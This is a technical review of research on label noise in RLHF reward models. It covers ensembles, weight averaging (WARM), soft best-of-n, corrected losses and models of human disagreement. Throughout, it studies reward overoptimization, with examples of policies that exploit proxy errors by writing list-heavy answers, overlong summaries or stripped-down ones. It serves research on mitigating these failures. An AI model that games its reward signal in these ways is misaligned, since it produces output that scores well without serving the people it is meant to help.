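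The selecting proxy overstated the improvement by 0.53 points, judged by proxies with a different pretraining seed. About 0.25 points of that error were specific to the selecting proxy, and a finetune ensemble could average most of them away. The other 0.28 were common to proxies from the same pretrained model, so a finetune ensemble would keep them. Errors common to all 25 proxies, such as those caused by wrong labels in their shared training data, don't appear in this comparison.

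The final results follow the same order. With best-of-64 on summaries, responses selected by a single 3-billion-parameter proxy won 85.3% of comparisons against the initial policy on average. Those selected by a finetune ensemble with mean optimization won 87.3%, and those selected by a pretrain ensemble won 90.0%. The judge, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data, may have shared some of the proxies' errors. PaLM 2, a separately trained language model, also preferred the ensembles' responses, but its judgments showed more overoptimization under PPO.

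For PPO on summaries, the table shows how the larger T5 model's score changed when Eisenstein and colleagues loosened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. Both ensembles use mean optimization:

| Proxy size | Single proxy | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
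| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

The looser penalty lowered the score in every case with the smallest proxies. With the middle size, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 was enough to stop overoptimization for WCO and UWO, but penalties from different setups aren't comparable unless the reward scales match.

The smallest proxies, which were the least accurate, also offer some indirect support for conservative objectives under noise. With best-of-n on summaries, taking the minimum score did slightly better than taking the mean for these proxies, while the mean did better for the 3-billion-parameter proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small models. If flipped labels also raise the variance, conservative rules might help for the same reason. However, the differences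 were small, and the minimum did worse than other rules overall.

A search for errors that no ensemble had prevented found five. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries from policies trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy became very short and left out numbers. The members of the pretrain ensemble all made the same mistakes, and the ensemble made them too.

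Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that this extremal error causes the fall in gold score. Flipped labels don't prevent it, because all five members can still learn the same preference, such as favoring longer answers.

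More recent work supports the objection. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four learned judges reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent may be somewhat higher than they estimated, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share.

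Another test compared aggregation rules on grade-school math problems, where correct answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges chose among them. The full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Across 120 test problems, mean optimization selected 12 correct answers, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each selected 13. One extra correct answer is not evidence for the conservative rules, but the small model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest advantage.

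Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and most attempts to reduce it leave the ensemble members with more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final linear layers, and others whose members each have their own LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout the network. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles were better at preventing reward hacking, as one would expect if members need to differ enough to make different mistakes.

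WCO can also fail in a gold experiment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained proxies based on TinyLlama, a small open language model, on 20,000 AlpacaFarm pairs labeled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Both ordinary PPO and WCO overoptimized, and did so earlier than in the paper's main experiments, where a larger dataset had made the proxies more accurate. Flipping labels is partly like removing data, so an ensemble trained on noisy labels could fail in the same way if its members mostly share the same errors.

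## Which other defences have been tested with flipped labels?

Besides ensembles, the defences with the clearest evidence are averaging the weights of several reward models and making best-of-n less greedy. Both outperformed the plain method by more when 25% of the training labels were flipped, but the second helped only where n was already too large.

To show whether a defence helps more under noise, researchers have to optimize a policy against both a defended and a plain proxy, each trained once on clean labels and once on flipped ones. Few papers do all of this, although flipping labels has become routine. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs and calls this a standard protocol. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the 25% rate and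 cite three precedents, including Coste and colleagues and InfoRM, a 2024 method that applies information theory to reward modeling.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble has to run every member on every response. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merge the members into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. They start with copies of one pretrained language model, some taken from earlier checkpoints, and give every copy the same output layer. They then fine-tune the copies on the same preference pairs with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. Finally, they average each weight across the copies.

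Weight averaging works here because the copies share their pretraining and their weights stay close during fine-tuning. When the weights differ only slightly, a network's output is nearly linear in them, so averaging the weights gives almost the same result as averaging the scores. Weight averaging usually fails for networks trained from scratch.

Ramé and colleagues argue that the small remaining difference suppresses memorized labels. In their simplified model, one layer picks out features of the text and a second layer weighs them. Each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ, and a run that learns it uses it in both layers. For an input whose correct label is y (+1 or −1), a very large number of runs gives these combined scores:

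averaging the scores: y · Σ pⱼ|zⱼ|²

averaging the weights: y · Σ pⱼ²|zⱼ|²

Here |zⱼ|² is the strength of feature j. The factor pⱼ is squared because the averages of the first and second layers each contribute one pⱼ. In a network with L layers, the factor would be pⱼ to the power L.

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both score averaging and weight averaging. A feature that only 20% of runs learn has a weight of 0.20 under score averaging and 0.04 under weight averaging. With a finite number of runs M, the expected factor for weight averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M, where p is the probability that a run learns the feature. For p = 0.2 this is 0.12 with two runs and 0.07 with six, so a handful of runs gives most of the benefit.

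To memorize a wrong label, a network has to rely on some peculiarity of that text, and different runs may rely on different peculiarities. Such features would have a low p, meaning a low probability that any given run learns them, so weight averaging would remove most of their influence.

However, the simplified model contains no wrong labels and every feature in it points to the correct answer, so the link between rare features and memorized errors is an interpretation. Squaring also weakens correct but subtle features, since one that half the runs learn keeps only a quarter of its weight. If flipped labels mislead every run about the same feature, squaring barely reduces the error. Ramé and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if each reward model relies on length, the merged one will too.

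They also claim that averaging scores doesn't improve robustness to label noise, but their model doesn't support this. A single run that has learned the peculiarity gives it a weight of 1, and averaging the scores of many runs reduces that weight to 0.2. This agrees with Coste and colleagues, who found that mean optimization helped with flipped labels.

### How much did the reward models memorize?

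The experiments used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair, and Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of its labels. They trained the reward models, based on the much smaller PaLM-XXS, for 10,000 steps of 128 pairs. The dataset covers about 123,000 posts, so each pair probably appeared in training around ten times.

The resulting models reproduced roughly 45–49% of the swapped labels. Their accuracy on new pairs was about 77%, which must refer to unswapped labels, since accuracy against labels that include swaps could not exceed 75%. A model that had memorized nothing should therefore match about 23% of the swapped labels through ordinary mistakes. The excess suggests that these models had memorized around 30% of the swapped labels. Other pairs of models matched between about a third and over half of them.

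Averaging the weights of two models reduced memorization of flipped labels more than averaging their scores did. Weight averaging was slightly worse on correctly labeled training pairs, similar or better on new pairs of the same kind, and better on summaries from unfamiliar policies. The differences were small, ranging from roughly −6 to +2 percentage points across all four kinds of data.

Swapping labels also lowered reward models' accuracy on the test with unfamiliar policies, from about 76% to about 71%. Averaging two models trained on swapped labels, by either method, recovered less than one of those five percentage points. The test contains 92,000 comparisons of summaries, some written by policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so it is closer than most accuracy tests to the responses an optimizer produces.

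### Does WARM help more under noise?

WARM's main experiments use PaLM-L to label the pairs and a separate PaLM-XS reward model, the control model, to score the policy, whereas a strict gold-reward experiment uses one model for both. A high control reward therefore means that a second, imperfect model gives the responses high scores, and this model's rankings may differ even from PaLM-L's clean labels. PaLM-L also judges win rates.

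For best-of-n, WARM's advantage was larger with swapped labels. Ramé and colleagues plot the control reward relative to the best single reward model. With up to 8 candidate summaries from a PaLM policy, the lead of a six-model WARM reached roughly 0.14 points with clean labels and 0.25 with swapped ones. With up to 1,000 candidates from a T5 policy, it reached roughly 0.35 and 0.6, respectively. These are differences on one fixed scale, so unlike Coste and colleagues' percentage gains, they don't depend on where the zero lies.

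The win rates changed in the same direction. In the T5 experiment, the weakest competitor's win rate against the six-model WARM fell to about 38% with clean labels and about 30% with swapped ones. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, noise hardly changed the ensembles' win rates. The WARM reward models probably trained on each pair about twice as often as the models in those ensembles, so they may have memorized more label errors that averaging could remove. However, the two setups differ in many other ways.

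It is less certain that averaging weights beats averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two members, to save computation. A two-model WARM outperformed that ensemble under both optimization methods, but this doesn't show how WARM would compare with the five-member ensembles of Coste and colleagues. WARM also can't use worst-case optimization (WCO) or uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), since a merged model produces only one score. Because its members must share their pretraining, WARM can't be applied to the more varied pretrain ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues found most effective.

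The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare. Ramé and colleagues trained policies with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. WARM outperformed the single models and the two-member ensemble with both clean and noisy labels, but the main clean runs used a KL penalty of 0.003 and the noisy runs used 0.01.

An extra set of clean runs also used a penalty of 0.01. In the plotted curves, control reward peaked at roughly 10 with clean labels and 7 with flipped ones, which supports the view that noise lowers the peak. However, the same penalty may not have been equally strict in both cases, because flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores. The noisy policies moved up to about 175 nats and the clean ones up to about 700, although the clean runs also lasted longer.

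WARM's most quoted result, a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained on the best single reward model, comes from an experiment with clean labels. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline but didn't raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

Ramé and colleagues ran one strict gold-reward experiment, in which the control model supplied both the labels and the scores, but they flipped none of the labels. WARM still led by up to about 0.125 points in best-of-n with the T5 policy, around a third of its clean-label lead with PaLM-L as the labeler. They caution that changing the labeler altered how much the reward models differed from one another.

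*Alignment Tampering* (2026) later tested WARM, InfoRM and a third method, RRM, where the reward models preferred biased responses. PPO increased the bias with all three methods, fastest with WARM. The simplified model would predict this limit.

### Making best-of-n less greedy

Khalaf and colleagues change how they select responses and leave the proxy as it is. Soft best-of-n draws n responses, converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and picks a response with probability proportional to exp(λu). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A variant called Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and keeps the top one. This closely approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

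None of this corrects a wrong label. It only makes the policy less likely to select the response whose score the proxy overstates most.

To choose λ or n, an algorithm called HedgeTune looks for the point where more optimization stops raising the gold score. For best-of-n, this is where

∫₀¹ R(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with R(u) as the average gold score at percentile u. In one of their examples, R(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the gold score is highest at the 92nd percentile of the proxy score and falls to zero at the very top. The equation gives n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. HedgeTune needs some gold scores to estimate R, so outside a synthetic experiment someone has to pay for judgments by people or by a stronger model.

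Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded gold score, the average gold score from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds if the gold score rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but not in general. Suppose the gold score is 1 between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the proxy score and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.15 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 10, 0.13 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. HedgeTune could return the wrong turning point of such a curve.

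Khalaf and colleagues saw something similar in their own experiments, which follow Coste and colleagues' setup with 44-million-parameter proxies. They trained these on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, with clean labels and with 25% noise, using four random seeds each. For some proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy pairs, the gold score fell or stayed flat at first and then rose suddenly at large n. The researchers call this reward grokking but do not explain it.

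Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. The study's clear examples of it come from proxies trained on 10,000 and 20,000 pairs, which fits Coste and colleagues' difficulty in seeing it with 46,000 pairs. In some runs, the proxy disagreed with the gold model so badly that any amount of selection by the proxy gave a lower gold score than choosing a response at random.

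When the gold score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum as ordinary best-of-n and stayed near it as n increased. Its advantage at large n is therefore about as big as the decline it avoids. Label noise makes that decline worse, so it also increases the advantage. Soft best-of-n has little or no advantage over ordinary best-of-n run at the best n, with or without label noise.

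These datasets could also test the effective-sample rule, which predicts that a proxy trained on 80,000 noisy pairs behaves like one trained on 20,000 clean pairs. The published examples suggest that this isn't always true, since the clean proxies showed ordinary overoptimization while some of the noisy ones showed the late rise. But a few curves from four seeds are weak evidence. All the pairs also come from only 1,000 prompts, compared with 46,000 in Coste and colleagues' training data, so many of the additional pairs repeat prompts the proxy has already seen.

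### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A different approach keeps the wrong labels and changes what the proxy learns from them. With one flip rate ε for all pairs, the correction in *When Human Preferences Flip* turns the usual loss into

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)], where Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The bracketed expression is the probability of seeing this label after flips. The first term covers the case where the labeled winner is better and the label is intact, and the second covers the case where the other response is better and the label has been flipped.

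The correction matters most when the proxy is confident that a label is wrong. This table shows how strongly one label pushes the score gap toward the labeled winner, with ε = 0.25:

| Current gap Δ | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A flipped label on an obvious pair has a large effect on the proxy under the ordinary loss but very little under the corrected one. However, correct labels also have little effect under the corrected loss when the proxy is confidently mistaken. The correction also doesn't remove the incentive to memorize, because fitting a wrong label still lowers the loss, from at most log 4 (about 1.39) to about 0.29.

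The formula assumes that ε is known and the same for every pair. Both hold in a gold-reward experiment with uniform flips, but with human labels researchers have to estimate the rate. Suppose the true flip rate is 15% and a researcher enters 25% after mistaking a disagreement rate for a flip rate. If 80% of people would prefer one response without mistakes, flips lower its share of the labels to 71%. The corrected loss then trains the proxy towards a preference of 92%, so the proxy's scores overstate how much better the response is.

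Estimates of noise in real data vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The tool probably flags close calls and honest differences of opinion as well as wrong labels. If SHP's 48% were instead a uniform flip rate, its 355,000 examples would carry about as much information as 700 clean ones.

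Pan and colleagues object that many existing corrections assume the same error rate for all prompts, when annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous ones. Their method avoids this assumption by matching the model's predictions to only a fraction κ of the training data. But the method works best when κ is close to the share of clean labels, so choosing κ still requires a guess about the amount of noise.

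Label smoothing is a simpler defence that replaces a label of 1 with, for example, 0.9, which penalizes the proxy for being very confident about any pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that smoothing reduced the effects of noisy human preferences, as did reversing labels that were probably wrong. Smoothing narrows the score gaps, whereas the corrected loss widens them by removing the limit on their size. At a 25% flip rate, 10% smoothing lowers the best prediction from 0.75 to 0.70 and the gap from 1.1 to 0.85. A fair comparison under PPO would have to put both proxies' scores on the same scale.

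Accuracy tests can miss the effects of noise, so they can't show which of these losses best prevents overoptimization. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, for example, average accuracy on RewardBench was between 81% and 85% with systematic shifts in graded labels, compared with 84% without noise.

One method outside language models has been tested for its effect on an agent's behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct the agent's faulty reward function in a simple grid world. The labels come from Bradley–Terry sampling with an adjustable temperature. Performance didn't change when the temperature rose by a tenth, but it got worse when the temperature doubled, which lowers the chance of a correct label on a typical clear pair from 90% to 75%.

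### Defences described with clean gold labels

Iterated RLHF is meant to keep the proxy accurate as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 410-million-parameter policy to generate pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and labeled the pairs with the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm gold model. They then trained a proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels and optimized the policy against it with PPO. They ran four rounds of this process, with new responses in each.

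Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but some remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains diminished after the third. Combining the preference data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Wolf and colleagues don't describe any label flips, so their results don't show what noise would do. By the effective-sample rule, four combined rounds with a 25% flip rate would be only about as informative as one clean round. But each round would bring newly flipped labels, so reward models from different rounds would have different errors to memorize. Averaging them might therefore remove more error than averaging models trained on the same wrong labels.

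Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change the training loss instead. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final hidden state, a vector, by a set of output weights. They trace poor generalization to hidden states whose lengths vary too much, which produces extreme scores. To counter this, they add a penalty, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, that pulls the sum of all scores in a training batch toward zero.

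With reward models of 8 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on difficult preference tasks by more than 5%. Policies trained against them with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, wrote 40% less text on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had a 7% higher win rate. Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" to mean that a reward model becomes more accurate on familiar data and less accurate on new prompts or responses, which is a different problem from a falling gold score.

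They also follow the synthetic gold setup without describing any flips. The penalty on the sum of the scores might limit memorization, since fitting wrong labels confidently requires large score gaps. But scores of +5 and −5 add up to zero, so the penalty doesn't directly prevent the proxy from fitting a flipped pair with a large gap.

The table lists the defences by whether their experiments can show a change under noise:

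| Method | Flip rates | Optimizer | Advantage over a plain reward model under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimization, WCO and UWO (Coste and colleagues) | 0 and 25% | Best-of-n and PPO | Grew as a percentage of final gold score; roughly held in win rate |
| WARM (Ramé and colleagues) | 0 and 25% | Best-of-n | Grew in both control reward and win rate |
| WARM (Ramé and colleagues) | 0 and 25% | REINFORCE | Ahead with both kinds of labels; change in size unclear |
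| Soft best-of-n (Khalaf and colleagues) | 0 and 25% | Soft best-of-n | Grew at large n; little or none against plain best-of-n at its best n |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | No flips described | PPO | One condition only, so it cannot answer the question |
| Sum-to-zero regularization (Hong and colleagues) | No flips described | RLOO | One condition only, so it cannot answer the question |

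## Do random flips resemble human disagreement?

Random flips only partly resemble human disagreement. Flipping labels uniformly at random imitates annotators who sometimes click the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. But human annotators are also unsure when two responses are close in quality, misjudge particular kinds of text, and want different things from an answer. Each of these produces a different pattern of labels, and a proxy reward model learns something different from each.

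### Four models of disagreement

The two responses in a preference pair with a gold-score gap of 0.2 are almost equally good, while in a pair with a gap of 3, one response is clearly better. Uniform random flips reverse the label with the same probability, such as 25%, for both kinds of pair.

Bradley–Terry sampling gives the better response the label "preferred" with probability σ(gap). For a gap of 0.2 this is 55%, so it reverses 45% of the labels. For a gap of 3 it reverses only 5%. In a dataset with equal numbers of close and obvious pairs, both noise models reverse about 25% of all labels, but they put the errors in different places. The table also gives the score gap that a proxy would learn if it could fit each kind of pair separately:

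| Labels | Reversed, close pair | Reversed, obvious pair | Learned gap, close pair | Learned gap, obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0% | 0% | No finite limit | No finite limit |
| Uniform flips | 25% | 25% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bradley–Terry sampling | 45% | 5% | 0.2 | 3 |

Uniform flips ignore the gap in gold reward between two responses, so they corrupt obvious pairs as often as close ones. A person choosing between a correct answer and gibberish seldom picks the gibberish, but uniform flipping labels it as preferred a quarter of the time. The typical uniform flip is a much worse mistake than the typical reversed label under Bradley–Terry sampling, with an average gold gap of 1.6 compared with about 0.5 in this dataset.

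Another argument for Bradley–Terry sampling is that it reproduces human uncertainty as far as the gold model has captured it. The usual gold reward models were trained on human comparisons, so σ(gap) already estimates how often people would choose each response. This only works if the scores are on the right scale, since doubling every gap in the example would cut the reversals to 40% and 0.2%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of robotics tests, makes the scale adjustable by multiplying the gap by a "rationality constant" β. Labels are random when β is zero and approach error-free as β grows without limit.

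A third model lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the prompt or the responses. Suppose annotators can't read code and guess on prompts that ask for it, but judge everything else perfectly. If half the prompts ask for code, the total flip rate is again 25%. The proxy would learn nothing about code but would have clean labels for everything else.

In the fourth model, annotators make no mistakes but have different tastes. Suppose three quarters of them always prefer concise answers and one quarter always prefer detailed ones. On pairs that differ only in detail, 25% of the labels go against the majority, and two random annotators disagree 37.5% of the time, the same as with uniform flips at 25%. Asking each annotator twice would distinguish this model from uniform flips. An annotator with a stable taste would give the same answer both times, but under uniform flips the two answers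 would differ 37.5% of the time. Both groups would also agree on pairs where one answer has a factual error, while uniform flips would still reverse a quarter of those labels.

### What a label reveals about the size of the gap

An error-free label shows only which of two responses scores higher. A response that scores 0.2 higher than another wins every time, as does one that scores 3 higher. With Bradley–Terry sampling, they win 55% and 95% of the time, so the win rate over many similar pairs indicates the size of the gap. Flipping 25% of labels uniformly at random doesn't restore this information, because both responses then win 75% of the time.

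Best-of-n needs only the order of the responses to a prompt, but PPO maximizes an average score, so the sizes of the gaps matter. Imagine a change in writing style that improves the response by 0.2 on 90% of prompts and makes it worse by 3 on the other 10%. The average gold score falls by 0.12. A proxy that has learned a gap of 1.1 for every pair would instead register an average gain of 0.88, and PPO would adopt the new style unless it could learn to use it only where it helps. (A real proxy would recover some of the gap sizes, because much better responses also beat more opponents.)

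Graded human labels carry similar information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* used labels on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and compared a reward model that uses the levels with one that keeps only the direction. On RewardBench, the graded model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, and the direction-only model ranked 433 wrongly. The graded model's average score gap in the wrong direction was also smaller, at 0.5 compared with 3.8, but this comparison is weaker because the two models may score on different scales.

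Sampling also makes labels on close pairs much less informative. By the effective-sample rule, labels on the close pairs in the example keep 1% of their value and labels on the obvious pairs keep 82%, while under uniform flips both keep 25%. A proxy trained on sampled labels would therefore learn large differences in quality easily and small ones very slowly. A feature that matters equally in both kinds of pair loses half its signal under either noise model. This may be why the Google researchers who varied the noise rate found that uniform flips and Bradley–Terry sampling did similar harm at equal rates.

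### Errors that average out and errors that don't

With uniform flips, the better option still wins most of its comparisons, so enough data reveals it. A bias that annotators share can make the worse option win most of the time, and more data then makes the proxy more confident in the wrong ranking.

Suppose the gold model prefers the shorter response in 60% of pairs. Annotators who favor longer responses choose the longer one in 40% of those pairs and never make the opposite mistake. They therefore mislabel 24% of all pairs, which is about the usual flip rate. Shorter responses win only 36% of comparisons under these labels, but would win 55% if the same share of labels were flipped uniformly at random.

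As in the earlier example of a rare feature, uniform flips occasionally produce a misleading majority for the longer responses among 100 such pairs, but almost never among 10,000. The shared bias produces that majority almost every time with 100 pairs and even more reliably with 10,000. With the biased labels, the proxy learns to reward length, and a policy trained against it writes longer answers.

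The usual safeguards don't catch this bias. Held-out labels from the same annotators also contain it, so learning it raises the proxy's validation accuracy. Every member of an ensemble learns it too. Correcting the loss for uniform flips increases the error. If the true win rate of shorter responses is 60% but the labels show 36%, a correction that assumes a 24% flip rate lowers the estimate to 23%.

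Researchers could easily add such a bias to a gold-reward experiment by reversing labels only where the shorter response had won. They could then use the gold score to measure how much harm the proxy's bias toward longer responses did.

Stable differences in taste don't average out either, but they leave no single correct answer to recover. In the example with concise and detailed answers, more data would make it clearer that the majority prefers concise ones. A policy optimized against a proxy trained on these labels would badly serve the quarter of people who prefer detailed answers, and the labels don't record how strongly either group feels. A single gold model can't represent this disagreement because its scores define one standard for everyone. AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators comes closer.

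### How people contradict themselves

The best way to separate these explanations is to ask the same person similar questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this using existing ratings of chatbot responses from the PRISM dataset and of how harmful prompts are from PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 100 points. They looked for similar items that one annotator had rated at least 15 points apart, and found this in 20% of the candidate pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

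In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had rated an identical response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57% of these cases to the annotator having no real opinion, and another 32% to preferences formed on the spot, depending on what the annotator happens to notice. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like careless reading.

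Opinions about a greeting are nearly random, so these cases resemble the coin tosses that Bradley–Terry sampling produces on close pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a similar interpretation for some preferences formed on the spot. They write that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some responses reflect no preference and others depend on the wording or order of the question.

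In PluriHarms, annotators rated three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different phrasing, and 17% of the time an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. If many annotators respond to the same phrasing in the same way, a reward model will learn to respond to it too.

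In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly more harmful. Annotators rated the wrong prompt more than 15 points higher in only 8% of cases. This figure excludes smaller reversals, and annotators rated prompts separately rather than choosing between two responses. Still, it suggests that people get far fewer than 25% of obvious comparisons wrong, though perhaps more than Bradley–Terry sampling alone would predict for very large gaps.

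Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence for systematic error is that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. The half with the lowest rates of inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but removing half the annotators would move the overall average by only about half as much.)

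Random errors could also cause this pattern, because the scale has ends. If a prompt deserves a 90 and an annotator gives a random rating a third of the time, the average falls to about 77. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. These effects would explain the difference only if most of the prompts deserve ratings well above the middle. Preference pairs have no such scale, so the bias might not appear in them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

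*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides clearer evidence of a shared error. In its human study, priming people with different beliefs about what an agent could do significantly changed which of the agent's behaviors they preferred. People who share a mistaken belief may therefore err in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues, however, expect disagreement to be mostly random when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views and answer a question that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. Uniform flips are thus a reasonable model of the errors people make on such pairs, but a 25% flip rate is probably far too high for them.

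### Comparisons that measure true reward

Lee and colleagues measured what agents achieved after optimizing a learned reward. Their simulated teacher compares short clips of a robot's movement by their true reward, and it can be imperfect in five ways:

- It samples its choice from the Bradley–Terry formula.
- It flips 10% of its labels uniformly.
- It gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- It calls close pairs a tie.
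- It skips pairs in which neither clip is any good.

They tested each imperfection separately on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each. Both learning algorithms did fairly well with error-free labels, ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly with uniform flips or Bradley–Terry sampling. Label smoothing didn't help with the wrong labels. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, allowing ties or skipping pairs worked better than error-free labels that forced a choice every time. Some of the noise in human preference data may likewise come from making annotators choose between responses they consider equal.

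These experiments don't show whether uniform flips or Bradley–Terry sampling is worse, because Lee and colleagues didn't match the total flip rates. They also measured the true reward at the end of training rather than tracking it against KL divergence, so their results can't be used to locate a gold-reward peak. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, reuses three of the teachers: the error-free one, the one that allows ties and the one that flips labels uniformly.

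*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) combines all five imperfections and adds stable differences in taste. Each of its 12 or 100 simulated users has a preferred speed for a robot and, in some settings, a preferred height or energy use. The teacher samples each label from the Bradley–Terry formula and then flips it with a probability of 10%. In the earlier example with β = 1, this would reverse 46% of labels on the close pairs and 14% on the obvious ones. Making frequent errors on close pairs and occasional errors on obvious ones seems closer to human behavior than either noise model alone.

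Kim and Choi trained a separate reward model for each user, optimized a policy against it with PPO and measured the user's true satisfaction. Noise lowered average satisfaction in five of the eight settings and raised it in three. For a hopping robot with a preferred speed, noise raised average satisfaction from 0.25 to 0.31 with 12 users but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.24 with 100. The lack of a clear effect is not very surprising, since they trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of error-free held-out labels. Each user also had a separate model, so no single proxy was trained on different users' conflicting tastes.

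For language models, the Google study compared noise types only on policies trained directly on preference pairs, and Aouad and colleagues tracked gold reward only under Bradley–Terry sampling. Nobody seems to have compared gold-reward curves for different kinds of noise at the same total flip rate.

### Comparisons that measure accuracy

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compared two kinds of noise by their effect on a reward model's accuracy, without optimizing a policy. "Random" noise replaces a label with a random one of the seven levels. "Systematic shift" noise moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of an 8-billion-parameter reward model:

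| Noise | Share of labels replaced or shifted | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| Shift | 25% | 0% | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Shift | 50% | 0% | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| Shift | 75% | 0% | 80.8 | 65.5 |
| Shift | 100% | 0% | 84.6 | 64.7 |
| Random | 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| Random | 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random | 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
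| Random | 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The third column follows from the seven-level scale. Three levels favor each response and one is a tie, so a random replacement reverses a preference with probability 3/7. "25% random noise" is therefore much milder than a 25% flip rate. A shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or vice versa, but it never reverses a preference.

The paper concludes that its method absorbs systematic biases, but the shifts go up as often as down and so average out, unlike a shared preference for longer responses. The result does show that a reward model can rank responses well even when every label is off by one level. Scores under shifts ranged from 80.8 to 84.6 with no steady trend, so the drop to 80.4 with 25% random noise could also be chance variation between runs.

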